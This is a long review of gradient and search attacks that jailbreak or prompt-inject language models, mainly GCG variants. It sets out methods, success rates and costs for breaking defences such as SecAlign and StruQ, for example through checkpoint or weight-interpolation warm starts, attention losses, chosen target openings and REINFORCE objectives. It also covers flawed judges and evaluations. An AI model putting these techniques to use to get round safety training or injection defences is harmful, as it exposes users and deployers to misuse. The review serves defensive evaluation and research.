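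For one case, they plotted the target's probability over the whole attack. It often dropped when the search moved to a new checkpoint, but a few replacements usually restored it. They also attacked each checkpoint separately, starting from exclamation marks and using the same number of steps. For all but the first few checkpoints, these runs barely raised the probability above zero.

Attacking more checkpoints raises the success rate, as the two-token example would suggest. In a test on 20 cases, the attack solved 20% with 5 checkpoints, 45% with 12, 90% with 29 and 100% with 64. With 64 checkpoints, it took an average of 2,033 steps per case, or about 1.7 hours on an A100 GPU. The main experiment on Llama 3 used 102 checkpoints, which took 3,077 steps per case in the same test.

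Nobody has properly tested whether restarts could have done as well with the same compute. Yang and colleagues' restart baseline had only 500 steps in total and restarted a run only after 250 steps without progress, so it could fit in two runs at most. Plain GCG in the middle column also stopped after 250 steps without progress, and the experiment did not use the remaining steps for new starts. About 3,000 steps is enough for six ordinary runs. If every case had a 6% chance per run, six runs would solve 31% of them, and it would take about 34 runs to reach 88%. If the chances averaged 6% but varied between cases, six runs would solve fewer.

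Changes to the search helped far less than the better start. With the same step limit as Checkpoint-GCG, replacing several tokens at once solved 16% of the Llama 3 cases, a different loss solved 10% and a buffer of earlier suffixes solved 2%. The benefit of checkpoints does not depend on gradients. Yang and colleagues passed suffixes between checkpoints with a version of BEAST, a gradient-free search, and solved 80% of 20 cases, while BEAST solved none when it attacked the finished model directly. However, BEAST normally builds a suffix by adding tokens, and they had to change it to replace tokens instead, so the start may not be the only cause of the difference.

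### How much access the checkpoints require

Checkpoint-GCG assumes that the attacker has the intermediate checkpoints and knows the full prompt, including the system instructions. Outsiders rarely have the checkpoints, so Yang and colleagues present the method mainly as an audit that developers can run before releasing a defence.

An attacker may not need real checkpoints, though. For many open models, both the undefended and the defended weights are public, and one can mix them:

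mixed weights = (1 − t) × undefended weights + t × defended weights,

with t rising from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues made 51 such models for the SecAlign version of Llama 3. Passing suffixes along this series solved 90% of 20 cases, in 1,205 steps on average. This needs no access to the training process and no further training.

A developer's checkpoints can also help an attacker against a different model. Yang and colleagues optimised one suffix for ten prompts at once on the SecAlign version of Llama 3, then tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which is based on Llama 3.1 and has a newer version of the defence. The unchanged suffix worked on 63.9% of 198 new prompts, and on 78.3% after five more GCG steps on the new model. A suffix from plain GCG worked on none, even after 5,000 more steps. Suffixes from Mistral and Qwen also failed on Meta-SecAlign-8B, so this kind of warm start seems to require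 closely related models.

Checkpoint-GCG's 88% success rate is sound evidence that solutions exist, but it does not estimate what an ordinary attacker would achieve, because the checkpoints add information. Each successful suffix had 20 tokens and was in the same position as the suffixes that plain GCG searched. With the same step limit, plain GCG solved 6 of the 50 Llama 3 cases and Checkpoint-GCG solved 44. In at least 38 cases, therefore, the search space contained a working suffix that plain GCG did not find from its cold start.

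### Optimising attention before the target

Pandya and colleagues' attack, ASTRA, builds a warm start on the finished model, without checkpoints or weakened copies. It uses attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Each of a transformer's many attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. A model that gives most of this weight to the injected instruction is more likely to follow it. When Yang and colleagues tested suffixes from successive checkpoints of their own attack on the finished model, the model's attention moved steadily from the user's instruction to the injected text.

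ASTRA's first phase runs GCG for 350 steps with an attention loss. Each head's loss is 1 minus the attention it puts on the injected instruction. The total gives more influence to heads where a small change in attention would strongly affect the target's probability. Pandya and colleagues estimate this sensitivity in advance from gradients on ordinary instructions, and they ignore the least sensitive 75% of heads. The second phase starts from the first-phase suffix that made the target most likely and runs ordinary GCG on the token-forcing loss for 150 steps.

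Plain GCG ran for 500 steps in total, with the same starting tokens and the same number of tests per step. The table gives the success rates on 40 cases for models defended with SecAlign. Each token budget is split between a prefix before the injected instruction and a suffix after it.

| Tokens (prefix + suffix) | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
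| 20 (0 + 20) | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 (5 + 20) | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 (10 + 20) | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 (15 + 20) | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

With 25 tokens on Llama 3, ASTRA solved 23 cases and GCG solved 13. Both searched the same positions, so at least ten cases had a successful input that GCG missed from its cold start. With 20 tokens, ASTRA's lead on Llama 3 was only three cases. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 88% of a similar set of cases, also with a 20-token suffix, which suggests that ASTRA still missed most of the solutions at that length.

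ASTRA gets its extra information from the model's internals, which any white-box attacker can read. It also took about twice as long as GCG for the same number of passes through the model, because storing the attention weights uses so much memory. An equal-time comparison would therefore give GCG about 1,000 steps. That would probably not close the gap, since thousands of extra steps gained plain GCG only six percentage points in Yang and colleagues' test on Llama 3.

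Pandya and colleagues used ASTRA against StruQ only on cases that GCG had failed to solve, with the same suffix length of 20 tokens. ASTRA solved 10 of the 12 failures on Mistral and 8 of the 17 on Llama 3. They did not give GCG a second attempt at these cases, so variation between runs may account for some of the 18 successes.

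## Targets and losses that do not match the behaviour sought

ASTRA's second phase, like almost every search described so far, minimises the token-forcing loss on a fixed text. In the SecAlign tests, that text is the behaviour itself, because the injected instruction asks for one particular word. A harmful request has no single right answer, so the attacker instead targets an agreeable opening, usually a sentence that starts with "Sure, here is" and repeats the request. A search can therefore reach a very low loss on that opening and still fail to elicit the harmful answer.

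Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write down the loss that an attacker would ideally minimise:

ideal loss(x) = −log Σ P(y | x),

where the sum runs over every reply y that fulfils the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute this sum. A fixed opening is cheap to score, but its probability covers a different set of replies. It includes replies that start agreeably and then fail, and it leaves out successful replies that start with other words.

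For a harmless example, suppose that a model's instructions forbid it to name the colour blue, and a user asks for the colour of a clear sky. The attacker's target is the opening "Sure, the colour is". Two suffixes lead to these replies:

| Reply | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| The opening, then "blue" | 6% | 1% |
| The opening, then "one I can't name" | 54% | 0% |
| "Blue", with no opening | 0% | 80% |
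| Plain refusal | 40% | 19% |
| **Loss on the opening** | 0.51 | 4.61 |
| **Chance of naming the colour** | 6% | 81% |

A search that minimises the loss would choose suffix A and discard suffix B, although B works more than thirteen times as often.

### How often the opening leads nowhere

Zhu and colleagues ran GCG on 50 harmful requests to four models and labelled 800 replies by hand. They counted a reply as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. By that standard, roughly 90% of the attacks on each model failed. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely did, tending instead to give the opening and then stop, or to turn the answer into something harmless. Attacks with a lower loss met fewer outright refusals but more of these other failures, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

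The researchers then skipped the search, wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves and let the model continue. This is equivalent to a search that reaches a loss of zero. Outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG, which shows that forcing the opening is often not enough. This success rate is not a strict upper limit for suffixes, because a suffix can also influence what follows the opening.

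The target opening can also be needlessly hard to force. Llama 3 usually starts its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues dropped "Sure" from the target, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

### Openings chosen to suit the model

AdvPrefix chooses an opening for the response to suit each model and request. It generates candidates using versions of open models without refusal training. It then favours openings that often lead to harmful completions when the target model is forced to start with them, and that have a fairly high probability before the search. These aims often conflict, since a longer opening makes a harmful completion more likely but is itself less probable.

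The table gives success rates for GCG with a 20-token suffix. In the last column, the search could force any of four chosen openings.

| Model | Standard opening | One chosen opening | Four chosen openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13% | 55% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 45% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 42% | 40% |

With one chosen opening, outright refusals on Llama 3 fell from 46% to 24% and incomplete answers from 22% to 4%. On Gemma 2, refusals rose from 4% to 17%, but unfaithful answers fell from 68% to 35%. The new openings were apparently harder to force on Gemma 2, but once forced, they led to faithful answers much more often.

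Improving the search also helps little when the target is poor. When Zhu and colleagues doubled the suffix to 40 tokens, success with the standard opening changed from 13% to 16% on Llama 3 and from 11% to 10% on Gemma 2. With one chosen opening, it rose from 55% to 70% on Llama 3 and from 42% to 51% on Gemma 2. The same judge model helped choose the openings and scored the replies, which could favour their method, but they report similar relative gains with three other judges.

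Ben-Tov and Sharif compared changes to the target with changes to the loss. They ran MAC on Gemma-3-12B for 15 harmful requests with three random starts each, changed one thing at a time, and scored each suffix on 100 other requests. They removed the refusal direction from a copy of the model and used the first 20 tokens of its answer as the new target. With this target, the median suffix scored over 1.5 times as high as with the standard one. Matching the copy's token probabilities instead of its text had a similar effect.

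Changing the loss brought no consistent gain. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried a loss based on the margin between the target token and its rivals, and one that ignores target tokens once their probability passes 60%. They also added terms that increase attention to the suffix or steer the model away from its refusal direction. When each search used ten requests at once, the attention term and the 60% rule reached about 1.5 times the median score of the unmodified method, but the new target reached about 2.9 times. These scores measure how well a suffix transfers to other requests, not how often the search succeeded on its own request. A different loss can still help in other settings, as the attention loss in ASTRA clearly did against SecAlign.

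### Optimising judged success directly

An attacker can also drop the fixed opening as the sole target and score whatever the model actually writes. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give each reply y a score R(y) between 0 and 1 from a judge, a model that estimates whether the reply is harmful. The search maximises the expected score

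S(x) = Σ P(y | x) · R(y).

The sum again runs over far too many replies to compute. But the derivative of P is P times the derivative of log P, so

∇S(x) = Σ P(y | x) · R(y) · ∇log P(y | x).

This is an average over replies drawn from the model, and a few samples are enough to estimate it without differentiating through the judge or the sampling. The formula, known as REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning.

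To reduce the noise, the method compares each reply with the others. With K replies, reply i gets the weight

wᵢ = R(yᵢ) − (average score of the other K − 1 replies),

and the search minimises −Σ wᵢ log P(yᵢ | x). In the colour example, suppose that one of four replies names the colour. It gets a weight of 1 and the other three get −1/3 each, so the search makes the successful reply more likely and the others less likely. If all four refused, every weight would be zero. Geisler and colleagues therefore adjust the formula slightly, so that the search then moves away from all four.

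Their version uses at most four replies, and only one is an ordinary random sample. The others are the standard opening with a continuation, the reply the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. Choosing replies this way biases the estimate, but it raised the success rate on Llama 3. The standard opening alone gave 35%, and adding the random sample left the rate about the same. Adding the harmful reply raised it to 56%, and adding the most-probable-token reply raised it to 73%.

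The table gives success rates on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own judge.

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

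A GCG step with the new objective took 9.4 times as long on average, because the search has to generate replies and test candidates on longer texts. A PGD step took 33 times as long. The extra time does not seem to explain the gain, because Geisler and colleagues also ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 steps, ten times the usual number, and the REINFORCE attacks still did better on Llama 3 for most running times.

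Most of the benefit came from how the search chooses among tested candidates. GCG worked well when it took its proposals from the ordinary gradient and used the new objective only to choose between them. Even with random proposals, selecting by the new objective beat standard GCG by a wide margin. This fits the earlier evidence that exact tests can make up for poor proposals, if the tests measure the behaviour sought.

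A well-chosen fixed opening can work nearly as well as REINFORCE with far less computation. On Llama 3, GCG with an AdvPrefix target succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 73% for REINFORCE with the standard opening. Choosing the opening took about five minutes per request on two H100 GPUs. A 500-step GCG run on one H100 takes about 11 minutes with a fixed opening and up to 110 minutes with REINFORCE. Combining the two methods succeeded 81% of the time.

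Some of REINFORCE's gain may come from exploiting the judge. The GCG experiments used the same judge to guide the search and score the result, while the PGD experiments used one judge to guide and another to score. On Gemma 1.1 2B, PGD with REINFORCE succeeded 96% of the time according to the guiding judge and 70% according to the scoring judge, for replies of the same length. With the fixed opening, the corresponding rates were 66% and 58%. On Llama 3, the scoring judge rated REINFORCE below the fixed opening on 128-token replies (48% against 55%) but above it on 512-token replies (69% against 57%).

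### Why the loss can rank methods but mislead about a run

Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark ranked 14 search methods by loss and by harmfulness, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. This seems to contradict the points above. If a lower loss goes with more success that reliably, the fixed opening looks like a good target.

But the correlation is between averages over 180 runs per method, so it can be high even if most low-loss runs fail. Suppose a run succeeds 30% of the time if its loss falls below 1, and never otherwise. Three methods that get below 1 in 90%, 60% and 10% of their runs would have success rates of 27%, 18% and 3%, and ranking them by loss would give the same order. All 14 methods also used the same targets, so a poor target could lower every success rate without changing the order. And the methods differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely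 than it would be among the best methods alone.

In individual runs, the loss can be a poor guide to whether the attack worked. In one of Geisler and colleagues' examples, GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then completed it harmlessly. In a REINFORCE run on Llama 3, the loss on the standard opening fell at first, then rose again after the model's default reply had become harmful at step 17. Judged by that loss alone, the attack would have seemed to be getting worse. The loss is thus a reasonable way to compare search methods on the same target, but comparing targets, or telling whether one attack worked, requires checking the replies.

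### How judges and requests change the rate

Checking the replies also introduces errors. Tan and colleagues scored the same GCG attacks twice, once by whether the reply lacked a stock refusal phrase and once by whether GPT-4o judged the reply harmful. They took the requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from a set of harmful coding requests written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Requests | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o | Gap in points |
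|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% | 26.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% | 17.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | Not reported | 4.0% | Unknown |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | Not reported | 12.3% | Unknown |

The phrase rule was useless for GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers and rarely writes the stock phrases. On Llama-3.2-1B, switching from AdvBench to coding requests raised the success rate as judged by GPT-4o by 23.5 points, almost as large a change as switching judges made on AdvBench.

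Judge models also make mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' hand-labelled set, about 10% of the attacks on Gemma 2 had succeeded, but existing judges gave estimates as high as nearly 40%. The judges' errors were on incomplete and unfaithful answers, which the fixed opening tends to produce on newer models. The judges never classified an outright refusal as a success.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors distort comparisons. If a is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

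(share of real successes the judge detects) × a + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − a).

If an attack breaks each of two models exactly half the time, a judge that is 80% accurate on both can still make one look more vulnerable than the other. If the judge detects 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first model, the measured success rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% on the second model, the measured rate is 60%. The distortion is worse when success is rare. With the 76% and 16% figures, a true success rate of 4% would be measured as 18%.

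*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks judges against human labels on replies from four models and five attacks, including GCG and its REINFORCE version. Human labellers rated 6,642 replies that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they agreed that 1,437 of these, or 22%, were harmful, although its printed percentages for harmful and harmless are reversed. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance. The judges look worse here than they would on an ordinary sample, because the paper's selection leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

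The same paper found that human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as the attacks progressed. But the labellers saw only flagged replies, so the number of harmful replies could have grown even if the flagged ones stayed equally harmful on average.

The requests themselves may not test what they should. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from Chu and colleagues. Models answered these 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. Some were innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests on political activities.

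The number of replies per request also affects the reported success rate. Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG, but they took the best of 392 replies for their method and a single reply for GCG. Over 392 replies, a 1% chance of success per reply gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

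## Length, position and computing budget

Sampling more replies is one way to use more compute on an attack. An attacker can also let the search change more tokens, put those tokens elsewhere in the prompt, or run the search for longer.

### What extra tokens do

Each extra token multiplies the number of possible suffixes by the size of the vocabulary. If a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary ignored the added token, there would be 32,000 times as many working suffixes, but they would make up the same share of all possible suffixes.

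Extra tokens can also let the search escape a local minimum. In the earlier two-token example, the search was stuck at aa (loss 1) because ab and ba were worse (loss 2), although bb had a loss of 0. Suppose a third position is added, where the token c lowers the loss of aa to 0.9 and the loss of ab to 0.5, and leaves bb at 0. The search can then go from aa to aac, abc and bbc, with the loss falling at every step.

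A longer suffix gives the search more replacements to choose from. GCG's 512 tests per step come to about 26 per position for a 20-token suffix and about 13 for a 40-token one. On a fixed budget, a longer suffix can therefore do worse, as it did in Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search on Gemma-7B.

Few experiments change only the length. Zhu and colleagues came close when they doubled GCG's suffix to 40 tokens. The longer suffix helped much more with a well-chosen target opening than with the standard one. ASTRA also did better with more tokens, but the extra tokens went in front of the injected instruction, so position changed along with length.

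A finished suffix may contain tokens it no longer needs. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Mask-GCG* (2025) found that only some positions contribute meaningfully to the attack. A search with a shorter suffix might still have failed. In the example above, bb works without the c, but the search needed the c to find it.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DJA, a method that starts with a short suffix and lengthens it only when the search stops making progress. Its suffixes averaged 7.3 tokens over 40 open models, and 3.2 on Llama 3 8B. But DJA also changes the target during the search. It samples up to 100 replies, picks a harmful one and uses its first 20 tokens as the target, so the target is text that the model already produces some of the time. These easier targets may explain the short suffixes.

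### Tokens before, after and inside the request

A transformer computes each position only from the text up to that point, so tokens after the request can't change how the model represents the request. They can only influence what follows, mainly the markers that end the user's turn and the reply. Tokens before the request can change how the model represents it, but they are further from the reply.

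In the 2023 tests, distance seemed to matter enormously: ARCA often succeeded on LLaMA with its tokens after the question but hardly ever with them before it. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found much smaller differences when they ran GCG in both positions on 100 harmful requests:

| Model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
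| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% |

The suffix is clearly better on Mistral and the prefix is probably better on Qwen2.5, while the other differences could be due to chance. Moving the optimised tokens to the other end of the request sometimes helped. On Vicuna, tokens optimised as a prefix worked for 99% of requests in at least one of the two positions, although this counts two attempts per request.

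Testing a candidate prefix takes more compute than testing a suffix. When the free tokens come last, the search can compute the hidden states of the request once and reuse them for every candidate. Changing a prefix alters the hidden states of everything after it, so the model has to process the whole request again. Prefixes also test a different weakness. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples, taught models to resist suffixes but did not reliably protect them against prefixes.

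Jeong and colleagues also tested positions inside the request. For each of 50 requests to Llama 2, they inserted five tokens at every possible point in turn and ran GCG for 100 steps. The end of the request never gave the lowest loss. This is weaker evidence against the end position than it may seem, because it compares one position with the best of many. If every request had 20 equally good positions, there would still be about an 8% chance that the end never gave the lowest loss in any of the 50 requests.

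SlotGCG measures how much attention a test token at each point receives from the markers just before the reply, then places more of the free tokens where attention is high. It raised GCG's success rate from 52–58% to 78–82% on three Llama models. The rate rose by 6 percentage points on Vicuna and did not improve on Mistral or Qwen2.5. On Llama 2 7B, the average number of steps to success fell from 138 to 41.

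The gain on the Llama models is large, but its cause is uncertain. Spreading tokens through a request also breaks up its words, which may make it harder for the model to detect that the request is harmful. It is also unclear how much the attention score adds, because Jeong and colleagues reported losses, not success rates, when they compared their method with randomly chosen points.

Eddoubi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that attention alone explains why an attack succeeds. In successful prefix attacks on Llama 2, most layers attended more to the request than to the adversarial tokens, and only the earlier layers attended much to the prefix. SlotGCG's score uses only the later half of the layers, so it may underrate positions near the start of the prompt.

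### How success grows with compute

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* fits a simple curve to the attack success rate s after an amount of compute κ:

s / (1 − s) = c · κᵃ,

where the constants c and a depend on the model and the task. The left side is the odds of success. If a = 0.5, four times the compute doubles the odds, which raises a success rate of 10% to 18%, one of 50% to 67% and one of 90% to 95%. The success rate therefore flattens near the top even though each fourfold increase has the same effect on the odds.

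The measurements cover a narrow range. The GCG runs had 10 free tokens, 128 tests per step and at most 128 steps. Most of the tasks were binary classification, such as spam or not spam, and the models had between 8 million and 14 billion parameters. There is no comparable law for jailbreaks with a 20-token suffix and hundreds of steps.

Using this curve also means assuming that the search always succeeds with enough compute. If a fifth of the cases had no solution, the success rate would level off at 80%, and a curve fitted to short runs could easily fail to show this.

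The computation a search needs can vary greatly between requests. Xiu and colleagues let DJA run for as many rounds as it needed, with up to ten optimisation steps per round. On MiMo-7B-RL, half of the requests took no more than two rounds, but one took 926. When requests vary this much, the success rate rises quickly at first and then very slowly, and the hardest requests would count as failures in a search with a normal budget.

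DJA eventually succeeded on all 100 requests for each of the 40 models. But its judge scored replies on the same five qualities that DJA used to choose its targets, and repeated rounds gave DJA many chances to sample a reply that passed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median request took one round, so sampling may have contributed as much as the search did.

Sampling a reply also takes much less compute than a search step. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), a GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, while a reply of 256 tokens takes 3.8 × 10¹². With the compute for one step, an attacker could sample about 87 replies, and with the compute for 500 steps, about 43,000. An attacker who needs only one harmful reply may do better to stop the search early and sample more.

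Defenders can also use compute, for adversarial training. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training with ten times the attack's compute reduced that to less than 10%. But when the defender doubled the training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than double the compute. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* suggests that defence could eventually need less compute than attack if this trend continues.

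### Requiring readable text

Most suffixes that GCG finds look like gibberish. Some attackers want text that could pass for ordinary writing, which rules out most solutions. The usual measure of how ordinary a text looks is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a language model gives every token of a text a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. More surprising text has a higher perplexity.

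A search can include a perplexity penalty in its loss to favor coherent prompts, but Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that enforcing coherence often prevents the search from eliciting the target output.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, impose a limit instead. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text and used the counts to compute perplexity. Their limit is loose enough for 99.9% of natural text to pass, yet it rejects nearly all the prompts that GCG and random search normally find. They then changed each attack so that it considered only text within the limit, and ran it on 300 harmful requests. These are the average success rates over ten models:

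| Attack | No limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten template with random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

So the limit excluded almost every solution the unrestricted searches had found, but the searches could find others for most of those requests. The effect was larger on Llama 2 7B, where GCG's success rate fell from 36% to 24% and random search's from 82% to 63%. With a stricter limit, which 95% of natural text passes, random search had difficulty exceeding 25% on that model.

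Boreiko and colleagues also compare attacks by their total number of operations, which shows whether a constraint removes solutions or only makes finding them take more computation. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, they replaced the limit based on pair counts with one based on perplexity computed by Llama 2 itself. Random search succeeded 62% of the time under either limit, but the median attack took 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations under the model-based limit, compared with 5.2 × 10¹⁶ under the pair-count limit. With a budget between those two figures, the model-based limit would have looked much more protective than it was.

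### Suffixes that change when they become text

Readable or not, a suffix has to survive a conversion. The search works with token numbers, but most interfaces accept only text. An attacker who runs the model directly can feed in the tokens, while anyone else has to do the following:

1. Convert the tokens to text by joining their characters.
2. Send the text to the system.
3. Let the system's tokeniser split the text into tokens again.

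Converting a suffix to text and tokenising it again may not restore the original tokens. Suppose a suffix contains the token "sun" followed by the token "flower". If the vocabulary has a single token for "sunflower", the tokeniser will probably use it. The suffix is then one token shorter, the model receives an embedding that the search never tested, and every later token moves one position earlier. The loss can be very different, so a suffix that worked during the search may no longer work.

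Even a single token can change when a tokeniser converts it to text and back. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports that this happens to the exclamation mark, GCG's usual starting token, with Llama's tokeniser, and that the change made the suffixes unstable and altered their length.

The remedy is to convert every candidate to text and back during the search and discard those whose tokens change. Checking only at the end is much riskier. If each pair of neighbouring tokens had a 97% chance of coming back unchanged, independently of the others, a finished 20-token suffix would come back unchanged only 56% of the time. Replacing one token in a suffix that has already passed the check creates at most two new pairs, so about 94% of candidates would pass. Checking during the search therefore rules out some suffixes but rejects few of the candidates.

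### Larger and newer models

Larger models take more computation to attack, partly because each pass through the model requires more operations. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran up to ten GCG steps on Qwen2.5 models. Reaching a 50% success rate took 20 times as many operations on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model is about 15 times as big, so most of the increase comes from the extra operations in each pass. Their formula for counting operations implies that 50% success took only about two steps on either model, so we can learn little about long searches from these results.

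In Xiu and colleagues' tests, the average number of rounds DJA needed also rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2 on the smallest model to 8 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 56 on the 32-billion-parameter one. The pattern was less regular in other families. DJA needed 10 rounds on Qwen3-4B and 11 on Qwen3-32B, but 65 on GPT-OSS-20B, the most of any model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that on classification tasks without safety training, larger models were sometimes more robust and sometimes less.

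Newer models are not consistently harder to attack either. DJA took 34 rounds on Llama 2 13B and fewer than 2 on Llama 3.1 8B. In Boreiko and colleagues' tests without the perplexity limit, the template with random search succeeded more often on Llama 3.1 8B than on Llama 2 7B (97% versus 82%), but GCG succeeded less often (10% versus 36%). GCG may have done worse partly because its fixed target suits Llama 3 models badly.

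All these experiments used models with public weights. Outsiders can't compute gradients through the leading closed models, so they have to optimise a prompt on an open model and hope that it transfers. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B standing in for a closed model, and the transferred suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests. Success levelled off after the first few optimisation steps on the open model. A low rate in such a test could reflect poor transfer even if a direct search on the closed model would succeed easily, and only the closed model's developers can run that search.

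## What a failed attack shows about a hardened model

When a search fails against a model trained to resist attack, developers often report the failure as evidence of safety. The training may have removed the successful inputs, or it may only have made them harder to find. In a small example with two positions and two tokens, the search starts at aa and accepts only single replacements that lower the loss:

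| Suffix | Before training | Solution removed | Solution hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| ab | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| ba | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| bb | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Before training, the search goes from aa to ab and then to bb. After either kind of training, it stays at aa with a loss of 5, so its result is the same whether or not bb still works. Training can also make solutions much rarer without removing them all.

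### Obfuscated gradients in image models

Researchers studying image classifiers met this problem years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed they would withstand attackers with the model's weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which deny an attacker a useful gradient without eliminating the images that fool the classifier. New attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven and to 55% for the other, without changing the images more than the original papers allowed.

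A defence can obfuscate the gradient in several ways. If it rounds every pixel value before classifying the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero even though a slightly larger change may fool the classifier. If it adds random noise, the gradient from any one run can point in the wrong direction. If it passes the image through a very long chain of computations, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous.

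The most convincing exception was adversarial training, which trains the classifier on images that a gradient attack has altered to fool its current version. One classifier trained this way kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its designers' claims.

They also listed five signs that a defence is obfuscating its gradients:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
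- Attacks without the gradient work better than attacks with it.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds successful images when the gradient attack does not.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

They warned that these signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a defence that adds noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. In one test, a network's accuracy under an ordinary gradient attack was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 noisy runs, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network slightly less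 robust.

The signs of obfuscation are even less reliable for token searches. Random proposals nearly match the gradient on several language models that have no special defence, so two of the signs can appear without obfuscation. The last sign can also be absent when a search misses many solutions. Pandya and colleagues found that GCG succeeded more often against SecAlign when it could change more tokens, but it still missed inputs that their own attack found.

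### SecAlign and its successor

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) trained models on pairs of answers to prompts containing an injected instruction. One answer followed the user's instruction and the other followed the injected one, and the training made the first more likely relative to the second. StruQ, the earlier defence, only makes the first answer more likely. SecAlign's training used simple injected instructions without optimised suffixes, because generating the suffixes with GCG would have taken too long.

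The published evaluation covered 208 cases with three optimisation attacks, including GCG. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack:

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 45% | 8% |

This test was reasonable by the field's standards, since the attacks targeted the finished model and clearly worked on the undefended one. GCG's average loss against the SecAlign version of Llama 3 was higher at the end of the search than its loss against StruQ had been at the start. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness, but the loss also stays high when a successful prompt exists and the search cannot reach it.

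With better starting points, Checkpoint-GCG found working suffixes in most cases, of the same length and in the same position as those plain GCG had searched. SecAlign's training had therefore not removed such suffixes in those cases, though it may well have made them rarer. It is uncertain whether the training also made the gradient less useful. Pandya and colleagues could not detect a benefit from the gradient on these models, but the benefit is often small on undefended models too.

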